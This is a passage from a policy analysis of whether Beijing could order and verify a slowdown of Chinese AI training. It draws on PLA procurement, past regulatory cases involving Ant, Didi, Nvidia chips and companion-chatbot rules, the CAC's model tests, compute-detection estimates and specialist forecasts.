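| Companies reporting no state ownership | 764 | 48% | $100.8 million | 26% |

(The shares, and the number of contracts for state-owned companies, are calculated from the study's other figures.)

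Private companies won nearly half the contracts, but state-owned companies received most of the money because their average contract was more than four times as large. The biggest winner among the state-owned companies was CETC, a defence electronics group, with 90 contracts. McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' descriptions of themselves, so some of the "private" companies may have state owners they don't mention. About a quarter of the notices gave no price.

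Most of these purchases have little to do with training frontier models. The PLA bought drone simulators, translation software and tools for combining data from different sensors. The contracts with published prices came to $535.5 million over two years, less than the cost of the data centre in Jiashan. A cap on very large training runs would not affect most of this work. However, the notices cover only the public part of military buying, and a secret programme to train a very large model probably would not advertise for suppliers.

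The PLA's demand for AI seems to be broad and growing. The number of notices from May to December rose by a fifth between 2023 and 2024. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years, covering uses from command and cyber operations to surveillance and targeting. Commanders who want AI for these purposes would probably oppose a slowdown before Xi announced it, at least if they thought it would apply to them.

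### What military writers admit

Chinese military experts are less confident about AI than this buying might suggest. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese journal articles on the subject from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of those 59, and people in the defence industry wrote 16.

Many of the complaints are about data. Experts from a naval academy in Dalian wrote that the armed forces still keep some records on paper. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data, and exercises are a poor substitute. The services also have trouble sharing their data. Other articles criticise China's sensors, military communications, technical standards and testing, or warn that an enemy could corrupt the data used to train a system.

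Several authors distrust AI itself. They worry that officers can't tell why a system recommends an attack, and that losing control of a system could start or widen a war. At least one expert explicitly calls for caution in using AI. This is some reason to think parts of the PLA would accept limits on letting AI control weapons. But the authors generally want China to overcome these problems through more research, and some want the military to work more closely with commercial firms. Slowing those firms would take away one of the proposed remedies.

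Bresnick cautions that these articles may not fully reflect reality, because many of the writers have no access to secret programmes and censorship may hide the worst problems. He also treated some recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness, because criticising the PLA openly can damage a career. That is reasonable, but an engineer may recommend better sensors only because he wants funding to build them. The articles were also written before Chinese labs caught up in large language models, so some of the technical complaints may be out of date.

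### Would a civilian order bind the military?

The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, not to the ministries that regulate AI, and Chinese law generally maintains this division. The cybersecurity law in force since 2017 and the data security law of 2021 leave the rules for military networks and military data to the commission. An order from the CAC or the NDRC would therefore probably not apply to a laboratory inside the armed forces.

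Xi could bind both the civilian ministries and the military, because he leads the Party and chairs the Central Military Commission. The State Council and the commission could jointly issue rules on AI training, as they did for flying drones in 2023. A single ruler could therefore still order a slowdown despite the military's separate chain of command. But Xi would have to give the order to the military as well, and he would rely on the commission to carry it out. His purges have reduced that commission to himself and one general.

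He would also depend on the military for information. Asia Society describes a "parallel channel" in which the commission's own science and technology body follows commercial breakthroughs, connects them to military users and passes assessments upward. Its local teams, set up in 2018, have been active in Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen, and seem to have kept working through the purges. Their job is to find useful technology and bring it into the armed forces, so they are poorly suited to policing a slowdown. If the services don't share data with each other, even the commission may struggle to learn which models each is training.

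Civilian agencies have more influence over the PLA's suppliers than over the PLA itself. Private companies that sell to the PLA are still subject to civilian regulators. MIIT oversees the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that won 114 of the contracts in the CSET study. If the PLA relies on outsiders for its most advanced models, a slowdown among civilian labs would gradually slow the military too, though the PLA could keep adapting models that Chinese labs have already published.

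A military exemption would weaken that influence and give civilian labs a way around the order. In the CSET data, 3,789 organisations appeared as bidders, so many companies could plausibly claim to be doing military work. A lab that wanted to keep training could seek a PLA contract, or move a project to a related company that had one. Such ties already exist for ordinary commercial reasons. iFlytek Digital, the private company with the most contracts, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives reportedly own it now. If a CAC inspector asked to see a project, the lab might say it was a military secret, and the inspector would need help from someone very senior to check.

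Xi might well exempt the PLA from an order to slow AI work if he feared falling behind the American military more than losing control of a model. Outsiders don't know how many advanced chips the PLA has, whether it trains its own large models, or whether any civilian official would have the right to check.

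## What happened when Beijing gave orders to technology companies

Beijing has given technology companies many orders that cost them money, and their responses have ranged from immediate obedience to outright refusal. Several of these orders went to companies that now run leading AI labs, so the record is a fair guide to how much those companies will give up when the state orders them to.

### Ant and Didi

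In the autumn of 2020 Ant Group, the payments and lending company that grew out of Alibaba, was about to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong for around $37 billion, the largest listing ever attempted. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech in which he accused regulators of stifling innovation and China's banks of thinking like pawnshops. Regulators called him in on 2 November. The next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing there, and Ant suspended the one in Hong Kong. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed officials, that Xi had made the decision personally.

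Ant could hardly have disobeyed, because a company can't list without an exchange and the exchange answers to the state. Later orders needed Ant's cooperation and took far longer to carry out. In April 2021 regulators told Ant to become a financial holding company, which would have to hold more capital. The overhaul lasted until July 2023, when regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan and declared most of the problems fixed. Ma had agreed to give up control earlier that year. A share buyback in July 2023 valued Ant at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of what investors had been ready to pay in 2020.

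In the weeks before the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the CAC suggested, but did not order, that it wait and check its data security first, according to the Wall Street Journal, which again cited unnamed people. Didi's investors wanted their money, and the company listed anyway on 30 June 2021, raising $4.4 billion. Two days later the CAC opened a review and barred Didi from signing up new users. On 4 July it told app stores to remove Didi's app. The CAC eventually fined Didi 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). By then Didi had left the New York exchange with its shares down by more than 80%.

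In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a podcast discussion recorded in the summer of 2026, the host Jordan Schneider cited Didi as proof that a Chinese company might defy its regulators, saying, "They were told not to list, and they listed." If the Journal was right, this is an overstatement, because regulators had only suggested that Didi wait. A company that receives a suggestion has to guess how serious the official is, and Didi guessed wrong. Other companies became more cautious within days. LinkDoc, a medical data company, shelved its American listing that week, and in 2022 Beijing began requiring a security review of any platform that held data on more than a million users and wanted to list abroad.

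The Didi case also gives a rare view of conduct that outsiders can't see. The CAC concluded that Didi had been mishandling personal data since June 2015, for example by collecting nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums. If so, this went on for six years before seven agencies sent inspectors into Didi's offices in July 2021. The finding deserves some suspicion, since it comes from the agency that was punishing the company, and two of the three laws it cited took effect only in late 2021. Even so, the CAC knew about the listing immediately but needed inspectors inside the company to establish what Didi was doing with its data.

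### The months when labs held back their models

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, China had no rules written for such chatbots. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies then delayed releases for three to six months while regulators wrote the generative AI rules and processed the first approvals. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when regulators approved the first group of models. Mint (2026) reported Sheehan's view that the testing requirements also pushed some companies out of generative AI.

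This is the closest Beijing has come to slowing the labs down, and they obeyed. They gave up unusually little by doing so, though. Every Chinese company had to wait, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so a lab that held back its chatbot lost few customers to rivals. L in the enforcement game was therefore small.

The labs also went on training models while regulators delayed their public services. Baidu announced a new version of the model behind Ernie in June, in the middle of the hold. Z.ai and Baichuan, another start-up, put the weights of smaller models online that spring and summer for anyone to download. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that make it work, and someone who has them can run the model without the company's help.

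Self-driving cars are a similar case. Chinese carmakers expected the government to approve certain systems in 2025 and had begun preparing to mass-produce the vehicles, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Regulators slowed the approvals after three students died in a Xiaomi car that was using assisted driving. The carmakers had already spent money, but they couldn't sell the vehicles without approval.

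### What the tests before release cover

In 2023 the approval process worked like licensing, but it has since become closer to registration. Before a company offers a model to the public, it runs a set of tests and sends the results to the CAC. It also gives officials accounts and API access, which lets their software query the model directly.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that sets out how the tests work. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination. For a manual check, testers draw at least 1,000 of these at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Testers also draw from two lists, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first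 list and no more than 5% of those drawn from the second. The second list keeps companies from passing with a model that refuses everything.

These tests are a burden, and Sheehan said that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their testing time on political and social content. When he spoke in 2026, the written rules did not require companies to test whether a model could carry out cyberattacks. He expected the CAC to add that requirement, and it had just made MiniMax add safeguards against generating malicious code. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said in The Star that California's AI law requires companies to plan for a system that exceeds human control or causes many deaths, while China's rules concentrate on controlling information and protecting data.

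The CAC has not normally asked for a model's weights, and companies do not repeat the full set of tests for every update. An official who followed the procedure would therefore know a lot about how a finished model answers questions. But, as with the registry, the official would not know what the company was currently training or how much compute it was using.

He might learn some of that by talking with the companies. Sheehan said that the CAC is constantly in touch with them and held weekly meetings with their policy staff, at least until a year or two before he spoke. The meetings covered subjects as remote as the Hollywood writers' strike. He thought it would be "self-destructive" for a company to release a much more capable model without warning the agency. Kevin Xu, who writes the technology newsletter Interconnected, said that no Chinese company had ever released a model to the public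 without giving notice or registering it.

Xu's claim is sweeping, but releases are public, so somebody would probably have noticed an exception. The CAC could also use the same meetings to ask about training, but it would have to take the company's word for the answers unless it sent someone to check.

### Loan data, training data and companion chatbots

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, often hears people ask whether Chinese companies can resist their government at all. In ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, he answered with a case from before the crackdown in which, according to the Financial Times, Alibaba and Tencent refused to give a national credit-scoring scheme their customers' loan data. The data were valuable to both companies, and Ding notes that government departments had been lax about securing such data.

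Beijing could easily detect this refusal because the data did not arrive. It seems to have lacked the will to punish two companies it was proud of. It later showed that will by halting Ant's listing. In September 2021 Huabei, Ant's consumer credit business, announced that it would share its loan data with the central bank's credit database. Huabei gave up much the same kind of information that the companies had earlier withheld, but under a different scheme, so this doesn't show that they dropped their original refusal.

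Companies have done better when they objected to a rule before it took effect. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told The Star that some influential technology companies have changed policies at the draft stage. In 2023, for example, the CAC softened its demand for accurate training data, and the final rules required developers only to take "effective measures" to improve the data. An inspector who found one false document could have failed a company under the draft, but under the final rules he would have to show that the company had not tried hard enough.

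The Star described a second change, which mattered more for training. Officials had first wanted all training data to comply with censorship and reflect "core socialist values". Early Chinese models drew on foreign open models, such as Meta's Llama, whose data included sites like Wikipedia and Reddit, and doing without that material would have set the companies back by months. The final rules instead held companies responsible for a model's output, and only if the public could use the model. ChinAI recounted a similar change to a technical standard, whose first version required companies to blacklist bad sources of training data. Later drafts dropped the blacklist.

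In 2023 Beijing proposed a rule that would have slowed AI training, though that was not its purpose, and withdrew it before anyone had to obey. Companies may not have been solely responsible for the withdrawal, because the leadership was itself anxious to catch up with ChatGPT. If companies won similar wording in an order to slow down, so that it required only "effective measures" to limit training, the order would restrain almost none of them.

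The bargaining resumed over companion chatbots. On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for services that simulate human personality and emotion, with comments due by 25 January. The rules would bar companies from designing a service to replace social interaction, and would require them to keep emotional profiles of users so they could step in when someone seemed likely to harm themselves. Chen He, who manages data compliance at a Chinese securities firm, predicted in a commentary translated by ChinAI that AI companies would object collectively.

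Chen was especially concerned about Article 15, which barred companies from training on users' conversations without "separate consent". Existing standards let companies use the conversations by default, provided users can reach the opt-out setting within four clicks. Good training data are scarce, and most people would presumably refuse if asked. Ding expected the authorities to weaken Article 6, which required training data to reflect core socialist values, because it would be very hard to enforce.

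The CAC and four other bodies, including the NDRC and MIIT, published the final measures on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The clearest reported change from the draft was a narrower scope. The draft covered services that imitate human personality and emotion in general, but Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that the final text covers only sustained emotional interaction and leaves out customer service bots and productivity tools. That article gets the list of issuing agencies wrong, so its account needs some caution.

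The duty to look after users remained. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists Article 13, which requires providers to promptly identify risks to users and respond. Another Digital Policy Alert entry covers Article 19, which requires them to give users a convenient way to leave. If the scope did shrink as reported, the labs gained something substantial, because the restrictions on training data would not apply to most of what they sell, whatever happened to Articles 6 and 15.

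Once the rules were final, the companies seem to have stopped bargaining and complied. The measures took effect on 15 July, and the South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents as the date approached. Both companies gave up a feature that users liked enough to build their own agents with, though neither depended on it for much of its income.

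### Orders not to buy Nvidia's chips

Losing compute hurts a lab much more than losing a companion chatbot. In the summer of 2025 Chinese authorities pressed companies to avoid the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip that Washington had just agreed to let into China again. In September the CAC went further. NDTV Profit's *China Orders Firms To Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* relayed a Financial Times report that the agency had told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Several companies had indicated they would buy tens of thousands. One unnamed source said regulators felt that Chinese chips were now good enough.

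Nvidia's accounts are a check on compliance that neither Beijing nor the labs control. The company sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before Washington temporarily stopped the trade. In November its finance chief, Colette Kress, reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the latest quarter and said the large orders the company had hoped for never came.

Widespread obedience is one possible explanation, but there are others. Kress blamed both geopolitics and growing competition in China. A day before the Financial Times story, Reuters had also reported that demand for the RTX Pro 6000D was lukewarm because some large companies thought it too expensive for what it did. If companies didn't much want the chip, their giving it up is weak evidence of obedience.

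In December 2025 Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the far more powerful H200, which gave Chinese companies a better chip to argue for. The Information reported that Chinese officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many they needed. Reuters reported that in January 2026 customs officers were first told to keep the H200 out, and that Beijing then approved purchases of more than 400,000 by the three companies together. DeepSeek reportedly got a conditional approval soon afterwards. These reports all relied on unnamed sources. In late February Nvidia still had no revenue from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would let any in.

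If the reports are accurate, the exemptions went to the strongest companies. That would make sense for a government that wants to support domestic chips without crippling its best labs. Such exemptions would be a bad sign for an order to slow AI work, since that order would have to restrain the strongest labs.

The labs could also obey without training less. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres equipped with Nvidia chips. Renting chips in Malaysia did not violate an instruction against buying them in China. Beijing could close that route, but in 2025 it had little reason to, because it was trying to change whose chips Chinese companies bought and did not object to the models.

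### The Manus deal and the export list

Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, was founded in China but had moved to Singapore by December 2025, when Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. The commerce ministry examined the deal, and the NDRC then led a security review. In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the parties reversed the deal.

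Beijing thus undid an American company's purchase of a Singapore-based company. It learned of the deal easily because Meta announced it. Its power over the parties is less obvious, though Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, and founders who move abroad usually leave relatives and colleagues behind. Beijing also investigated whether other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

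The same report described the talks of July 2026 about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. It relied on three unnamed sources, and some details came from only one of them. Officials reportedly discussed restricting both open and closed models, controlling who may fund AI start-ups, and treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the national security law. Two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

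Within days, the founder of Z.ai committed the company to open models in a memo that ended up on social media, and the head of MiniMax pledged 1% of the company's market value to support them. Schneider suggested on ChinaTalk that the companies were trying to hold their ground. Xu instead took the pledges as a sign that well-connected founders knew of no plan to stop them.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of export controls. The draft would prohibit exporting six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The prohibited group includes tools for attacking critical infrastructure and models trained on what the state classes as "core data".

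A large model's weights, source code and design would need a licence if the model passed any of three thresholds. The first is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 | How a lab might stay below it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations in training | None released so far; the largest used about a fifth as many | Activate only part of the model for each task |
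| 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max | Build the model slightly smaller |
| Among the world's top ten in performance, usage, safety or another measure | Uncertain, because the draft names no ranking body | Difficult, since the rank also depends on competitors |

American rules have already used the first threshold, which counts training operations, but ChinaTalk pointed out that it suits China poorly. Chinese labs are short of compute, so they favour very large models that use only a small part of the model on any given task, and these take far fewer operations to train than their size suggests. The threshold on parameter count does cover such models, but labs choose the number of parameters themselves. ChinaTalk also noted an incentive to publish large models before the list becomes final, because the controls will not cover technology that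 is already public.

These rules cover exports, but an order to slow down would need similar thresholds. If Beijing used the first threshold, the largest known Chinese training run could grow fivefold before reaching it. If it used the second, labs could keep using more compute and better data to train models with 1.9 trillion parameters.

The draft is milder than the July talks had suggested. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through websites, apps and APIs. Running such a model on servers abroad would count as an export, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reported that automatic licences may be available where a Chinese company operates its own data centre overseas, and for open-source technology. The companies' resistance may have softened the draft, but the commerce ministry may equally have intended from the start to control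 ownership of the technology without restricting sales of the service, as China had done with TikTok's algorithm.

Only one part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list, including exports already under way. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to a social media account tied to the state broadcaster and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). That is quick, though a state outlet has an incentive to publicize prompt compliance. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls themselves as a consultation draft, although the comment period had closed on 15 November.

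Some labs made changes before they were required to. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were worse at cyberattack and better at cyberdefence. Alibaba also did not release the weights of its newest flagship model. The draft was probably one reason for these changes, but American labs were making similar cuts, and Z.ai had reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model in August, two months before the draft appeared.

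Tencent reduced Hy4's cyber functions before releasing it. This is evidence that Chinese labs will hold back a dangerous ability in response to a rule that has only been proposed. The sacrifice was small, though, because the labs don't earn much by helping customers break into computers. Outsiders can test only the released model, so they can't compare it with the earlier version.

### Why a listing is easier to stop than a training run

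Beijing's orders took effect fastest when it could enforce them through someone other than the company. The Shanghai exchange stopped Ant's listing, app stores removed Didi's app, and customs officers can turn away a chip. None of these gatekeepers had anything to gain by disobeying. Power companies were also gatekeepers in the ban on cryptocurrency mining. A lab that already has its chips depends on no such gatekeeper, so Beijing would have to give the order to the lab itself, which wants to disobey it.

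Companies do not always obey, even when Beijing can see what they are doing. Alibaba and Tencent openly withheld the loan data, apparently thinking they could do so without being punished. After what happened to Ant, no company could be so confident. The clarity of the order also mattered. Didi ignored a suggestion, and provinces mostly carried on building after Xi's vague warnings in 2025, but nobody could misread an instruction to cancel an order for a named chip.

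Companies also obeyed more readily when an order applied to all their competitors. A lab that held back its chatbot in 2023 knew that the others were waiting too, because it would have seen them launch. An order to stop training would also apply to every Chinese lab, but none of them could see whether the others had obeyed. Many of their customers are also now abroad, where the labs would be competing with American companies that had not stopped.

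The tutoring industry shows how an activity banned in its visible form can continue in a hidden one. In July 2021 Beijing barred companies from teaching schoolchildren core subjects for profit. The listed companies closed those classes, and the founder of the largest, New Oriental, said it had dismissed 60,000 people. But parents still wanted their children to pass exams. Teachers went to work in private homes, some of them officially employed as housekeepers, and the education ministry soon began campaigns against them. A large training run is much harder to move than a teacher, but the lab would still want to continue after the order, just as parents still wanted tutoring.

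Public acts are better documented than informal orders. Exchange notices, fines and published rules are on paper, but the reports about Xi's role in the Ant decision, the advice to Didi, the loan data, the chip orders and the July talks all rely on anonymous sources. Reporters hear about an informal order when someone has a reason to leak it. If officials once asked a lab to delay a training run, and the lab quietly agreed or carried on, there may be no record of it.

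Beijing polices the release of models well but their development inside companies badly, so it could try to restrain development by restricting releases. It could forbid companies to release any model above a certain size, and the CAC would probably notice a breach within hours. A lab would then have less reason to train a larger model, but it could still use one privately to write its own code or to produce training material for a smaller model within the limit, which it could register as usual.

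## Whether hidden AI training could be found, and what specialists expect

To restrain training as well as release, Beijing would have to detect a run while it was still under way. The largest known Chinese run used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, an advanced chip introduced in 2022, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A lab would therefore need roughly 6,400 H100s to finish such a run in 90 days. The chips would draw about 9 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling. A run of 10²⁶ operations in the same time would need about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts.

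A training run that draws 9 megawatts is too large for a back room, but that is an ordinary load for a commercial data centre. Investigators would need several kinds of evidence to tell a forbidden run from permitted work.

### What Beijing can see and what outsiders can see

| Evidence | What Beijing could learn | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Who bought them, from makers' and importers' records | Rough totals, from companies' accounts and trade figures |
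| Electricity | Each site's use, from the grid companies | The size of a building and its cooling equipment, from satellite images |
| Contracts and cloud records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Little, unless a company publishes them or the data centre is abroad |
| Researchers | Where they work and when they travel | Who publishes, speaks in public or changes jobs |

The middle column describes what Beijing has the power to find out, but outsiders don't know how much of it any agency collects. In July 2026 Xi called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response" (ChinaTalk's translation), but he did not specify in that passage what officials should monitor. Johnson's article for the Jamestown Foundation (2025) noted that the state builds computing centres and sets standards for evaluating models. The state has an advantage where it owns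 the centre, since it doesn't have to demand records from a private company, but the owner is often a local government that needs the rent.

Cloud records are probably the most useful evidence, because a provider has to know how many chips a customer is using to bill for them. They are less useful for a company like Alibaba, which runs its own cloud, because Beijing would depend on records kept by the company it was checking, as it did with the coal plants that ran their own pollution sensors.

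The people who can lead a large training run are few and well known. In January 2026 one conference in Beijing featured the founder of Z.ai, the chief executive of Moonshot, the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models and a leading Tencent researcher, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Irene Zhang, a ChinaTalk writer, thought this would make it hard to staff a secret state lab. Many of the best researchers have lived abroad, and she expected Beijing to be wary of bringing them into classified work. If several of them disappeared from public life at once, their colleagues would notice. Their absence would suggest that a project existed but would not reveal its size.

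Outsiders are in a much weaker position. Zhang wrote that nobody has high-confidence estimates of how much AI compute China has, even though two of her colleagues had helped look for them. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't identify the chips inside or measure how heavily companies use them. A foreign government trying to confirm a Chinese slowdown would therefore have no reliable total to compare with the one Beijing declared. It might learn a good deal from spies or intercepted messages, but it would be unlikely to publish the results.

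Good records would matter to Beijing mainly because inspectors could use them to choose which sites to visit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 sites could host a large run, inspectors visit ten at random each month, and they recognise a forbidden run half the time. A three-month run then has a 14% chance of being discovered. In the enforcement game, that was low enough for either general obedience or general cheating to persist. If purchase and cloud records narrowed the list to 20 sites, the same number of inspections would raise the chance to 58%. Beijing might get better results from collecting records than from hiring more inspectors or threatening longer prison terms.

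### Progress without a large run

Much of the research that improves AI takes far less equipment than a large training run. Researchers usually try an idea on small models first, and these experiments look much like the computing that universities and ordinary software companies do. An order to slow AI work would apply to thousands of projects if it covered these experiments, but exempting them would let labs spend the slowdown improving their methods and make up part of the lost time as soon as it ended.

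Better algorithms also weaken a fixed compute limit. If, hypothetically, they halved the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, then after three years a training run at the limit would achieve what had once taken eight times as much compute. Labs do make gains of this kind. In November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times. Companies exaggerate, and Z.ai had a motive to do so because its flagship model was delayed. But if the claim is even roughly true, a regulator who watched only the size of models would have missed a large advance.

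Research and product work are also hard to separate, even when nobody is trying to mislead an inspector. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that developers train a model in two stages. Pretraining builds its basic abilities and needs a great deal of compute. Post-training then refines how it does particular tasks. A lab that post-trains a model to fix customers' software is improving a product, but it may also be making the model better at finding ways to break into computers. An inspector who saw only the chips and the job's description could not tell how much more capable the model had become without testing it, which few officials know how to do.

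An order to stop the largest training runs would therefore be much easier to verify than an order to stop making AI more capable. The narrower order might still be worth giving, because pretraining builds the abilities that post-training refines. But a ruler who wanted several years of delay would have to keep lowering the limit on run size as methods improved, and each reduction would bring more companies under inspection.

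### Compute rented abroad

Some of the chips that matter most to Chinese labs are outside China. Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and favours overseas providers, according to an anonymous source familiar with its operations quoted in The Business Times. The source did not think capacity inside China could make up for losing overseas compute. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Alibaba also relies heavily on foreign data centres, while other labs train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips.

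A US rule meant to close this route took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for computing arrangements with Chinese companies at data centres outside the United States above the equivalent of about 750 H100s. On the earlier assumptions, a cluster of that size would need more than two years to complete the largest known Chinese training run, so the rule covers any rented cluster that could train a leading model from scratch in a reasonable time. Operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, which American officials will decide case by case.

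Chinese labs have already begun to adjust. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia, looked harder for computing capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its Ascend chips. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that President Trump went further on 20 November, saying he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, though he admitted he had not yet discussed it with his advisers.

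When a Chinese lab trains AI in Indonesia or Malaysia, Beijing can give the company orders but can't send inspectors into the data centre without the host country's consent. Washington may be able to learn more than Beijing can. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, argued that offshore data centres may have given the United States a way to see what Chinese developers were doing. It offered no evidence that American officials had learned anything that way, but a data-centre provider that needs an American licence has good reason to answer their questions.

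If the rule works, more Chinese training will move to China, where Beijing can supervise it more easily. Officials could trace chips from Chinese factories to their buyers, and if chips were scarce, they could punish a disobedient lab by cutting its allocation. Beijing could then enforce an order through the chip supply, much as it used power companies to enforce the ban on cryptocurrency mining. Outsiders would see much less than they do now, so American pressure could make a Chinese slowdown easier for Beijing to enforce but harder for Americans to verify.

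The same pressure might make Beijing less willing to order a slowdown. The Hindustan Times article *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*, published in December, reported that Chinese analysts privately admit their companies will suffer greatly without American chips. A leader whose labs were already falling behind would have trouble explaining why he was slowing them further.

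### The ChinaTalk forecasts

Specialists have made few forecasts about whether Chinese labs would obey an order to stop training. The closest published odds concern the release of a powerful model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at cyberattacks, and through Project Glasswing it gave early access to organisations that needed to repair their systems. In July four members of ChinaTalk's staff described three scenarios for what would happen when a Chinese lab built something similar. In the first, the lab releases the model with little interference. In the second, ministries and trusted companies get it first, and the public later gets a restricted version. In the third, the state keeps the model to itself, and outsiders hear only rumours.

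| Writer | Open release | Staged release | Kept by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average (calculated) | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Schneider thought the crackdown of the early 2020s had taught Xi that he can't rely on the state to produce breakthroughs. Aqib became more confident of an open release after Moonshot published its powerful Kimi K3 model without visible fuss. Zhang gave more weight to China's history of secret strategic projects, including the atomic bomb, and to the difficulty of counting its chips. If she is right, the forecast will be hard to check, because outsiders wouldn't know the model existed.

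Beijing doesn't order labs to stop training in any of the scenarios. In the third, which involves the most state control, a fictional version of Z.ai takes over much of the other labs' compute and then builds better cyber weapons for the government. The other labs slow down, but only because the state favors Z.ai. The four writers seem to expect that Beijing, if alarmed by a powerful model, would control who could use it and perhaps help build the next one.

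In the second scenario, bureaucratic caution does cause a slowdown. Officials told to evaluate the model before releasing it keep evaluating, because none of them wants to be held responsible for what happens afterwards. They give in when American models pull further ahead. The scenario is fiction, but it fits what is known about Chinese ministries. It also suggests that officials might enforce a ban on release more strictly than the leadership intended.

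Matt Sheehan doubts that a lab would release such a model without warning regulators, partly because, he told ChinaTalk, the CAC has tried to change from a "bad cop" that punishes companies into an agency that helps them comply. A lab that surprised the agency would damage a useful relationship, even if it had passed every required test. Schneider was less sure, because competition is so intense that a lab might simply publish.

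Sheehan's argument is weaker for training, because a lab that said nothing about a new run might offend nobody for months. If the run failed, the CAC might never hear of it.

He also thought DeepSeek's success had restored some of Beijing's confidence, which makes a crackdown more likely, according to the pattern Carnegie described. The American chip rules may weaken that confidence again, making a crackdown less likely for now.

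### Whether Beijing would give the order

In September 2026 Beijing publicly rejected a coordinated slowdown. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium said on the Trivium China Podcast that the state newspaper China Daily had called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing had dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Schaefer thought China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

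Kyle Chan offered a simpler explanation in an essay that month. American labs worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems faster than people can follow. Chinese labs are working on it too, but they are short of compute and progressing more slowly, so they believe the danger is far off. Chan wrote that Chinese policymakers seem to agree and have little reason to slow down for a crisis they don't expect soon.

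Other specialists attribute the difference to how people think about the technology. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) consulted a dozen of them. Sheehan told him that Americans interpret every new result as evidence about whether human-level AI is near, while China's leaders have no such conclusion in mind and value AI for what it can do for many industries. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who called himself an outlier, thought Chinese labs were more serious about self-improvement than most people believe. He said they see themselves as followers who can borrow American solutions to the safety problems. A lab that thinks this way has little reason to stop and solve those problems itself.

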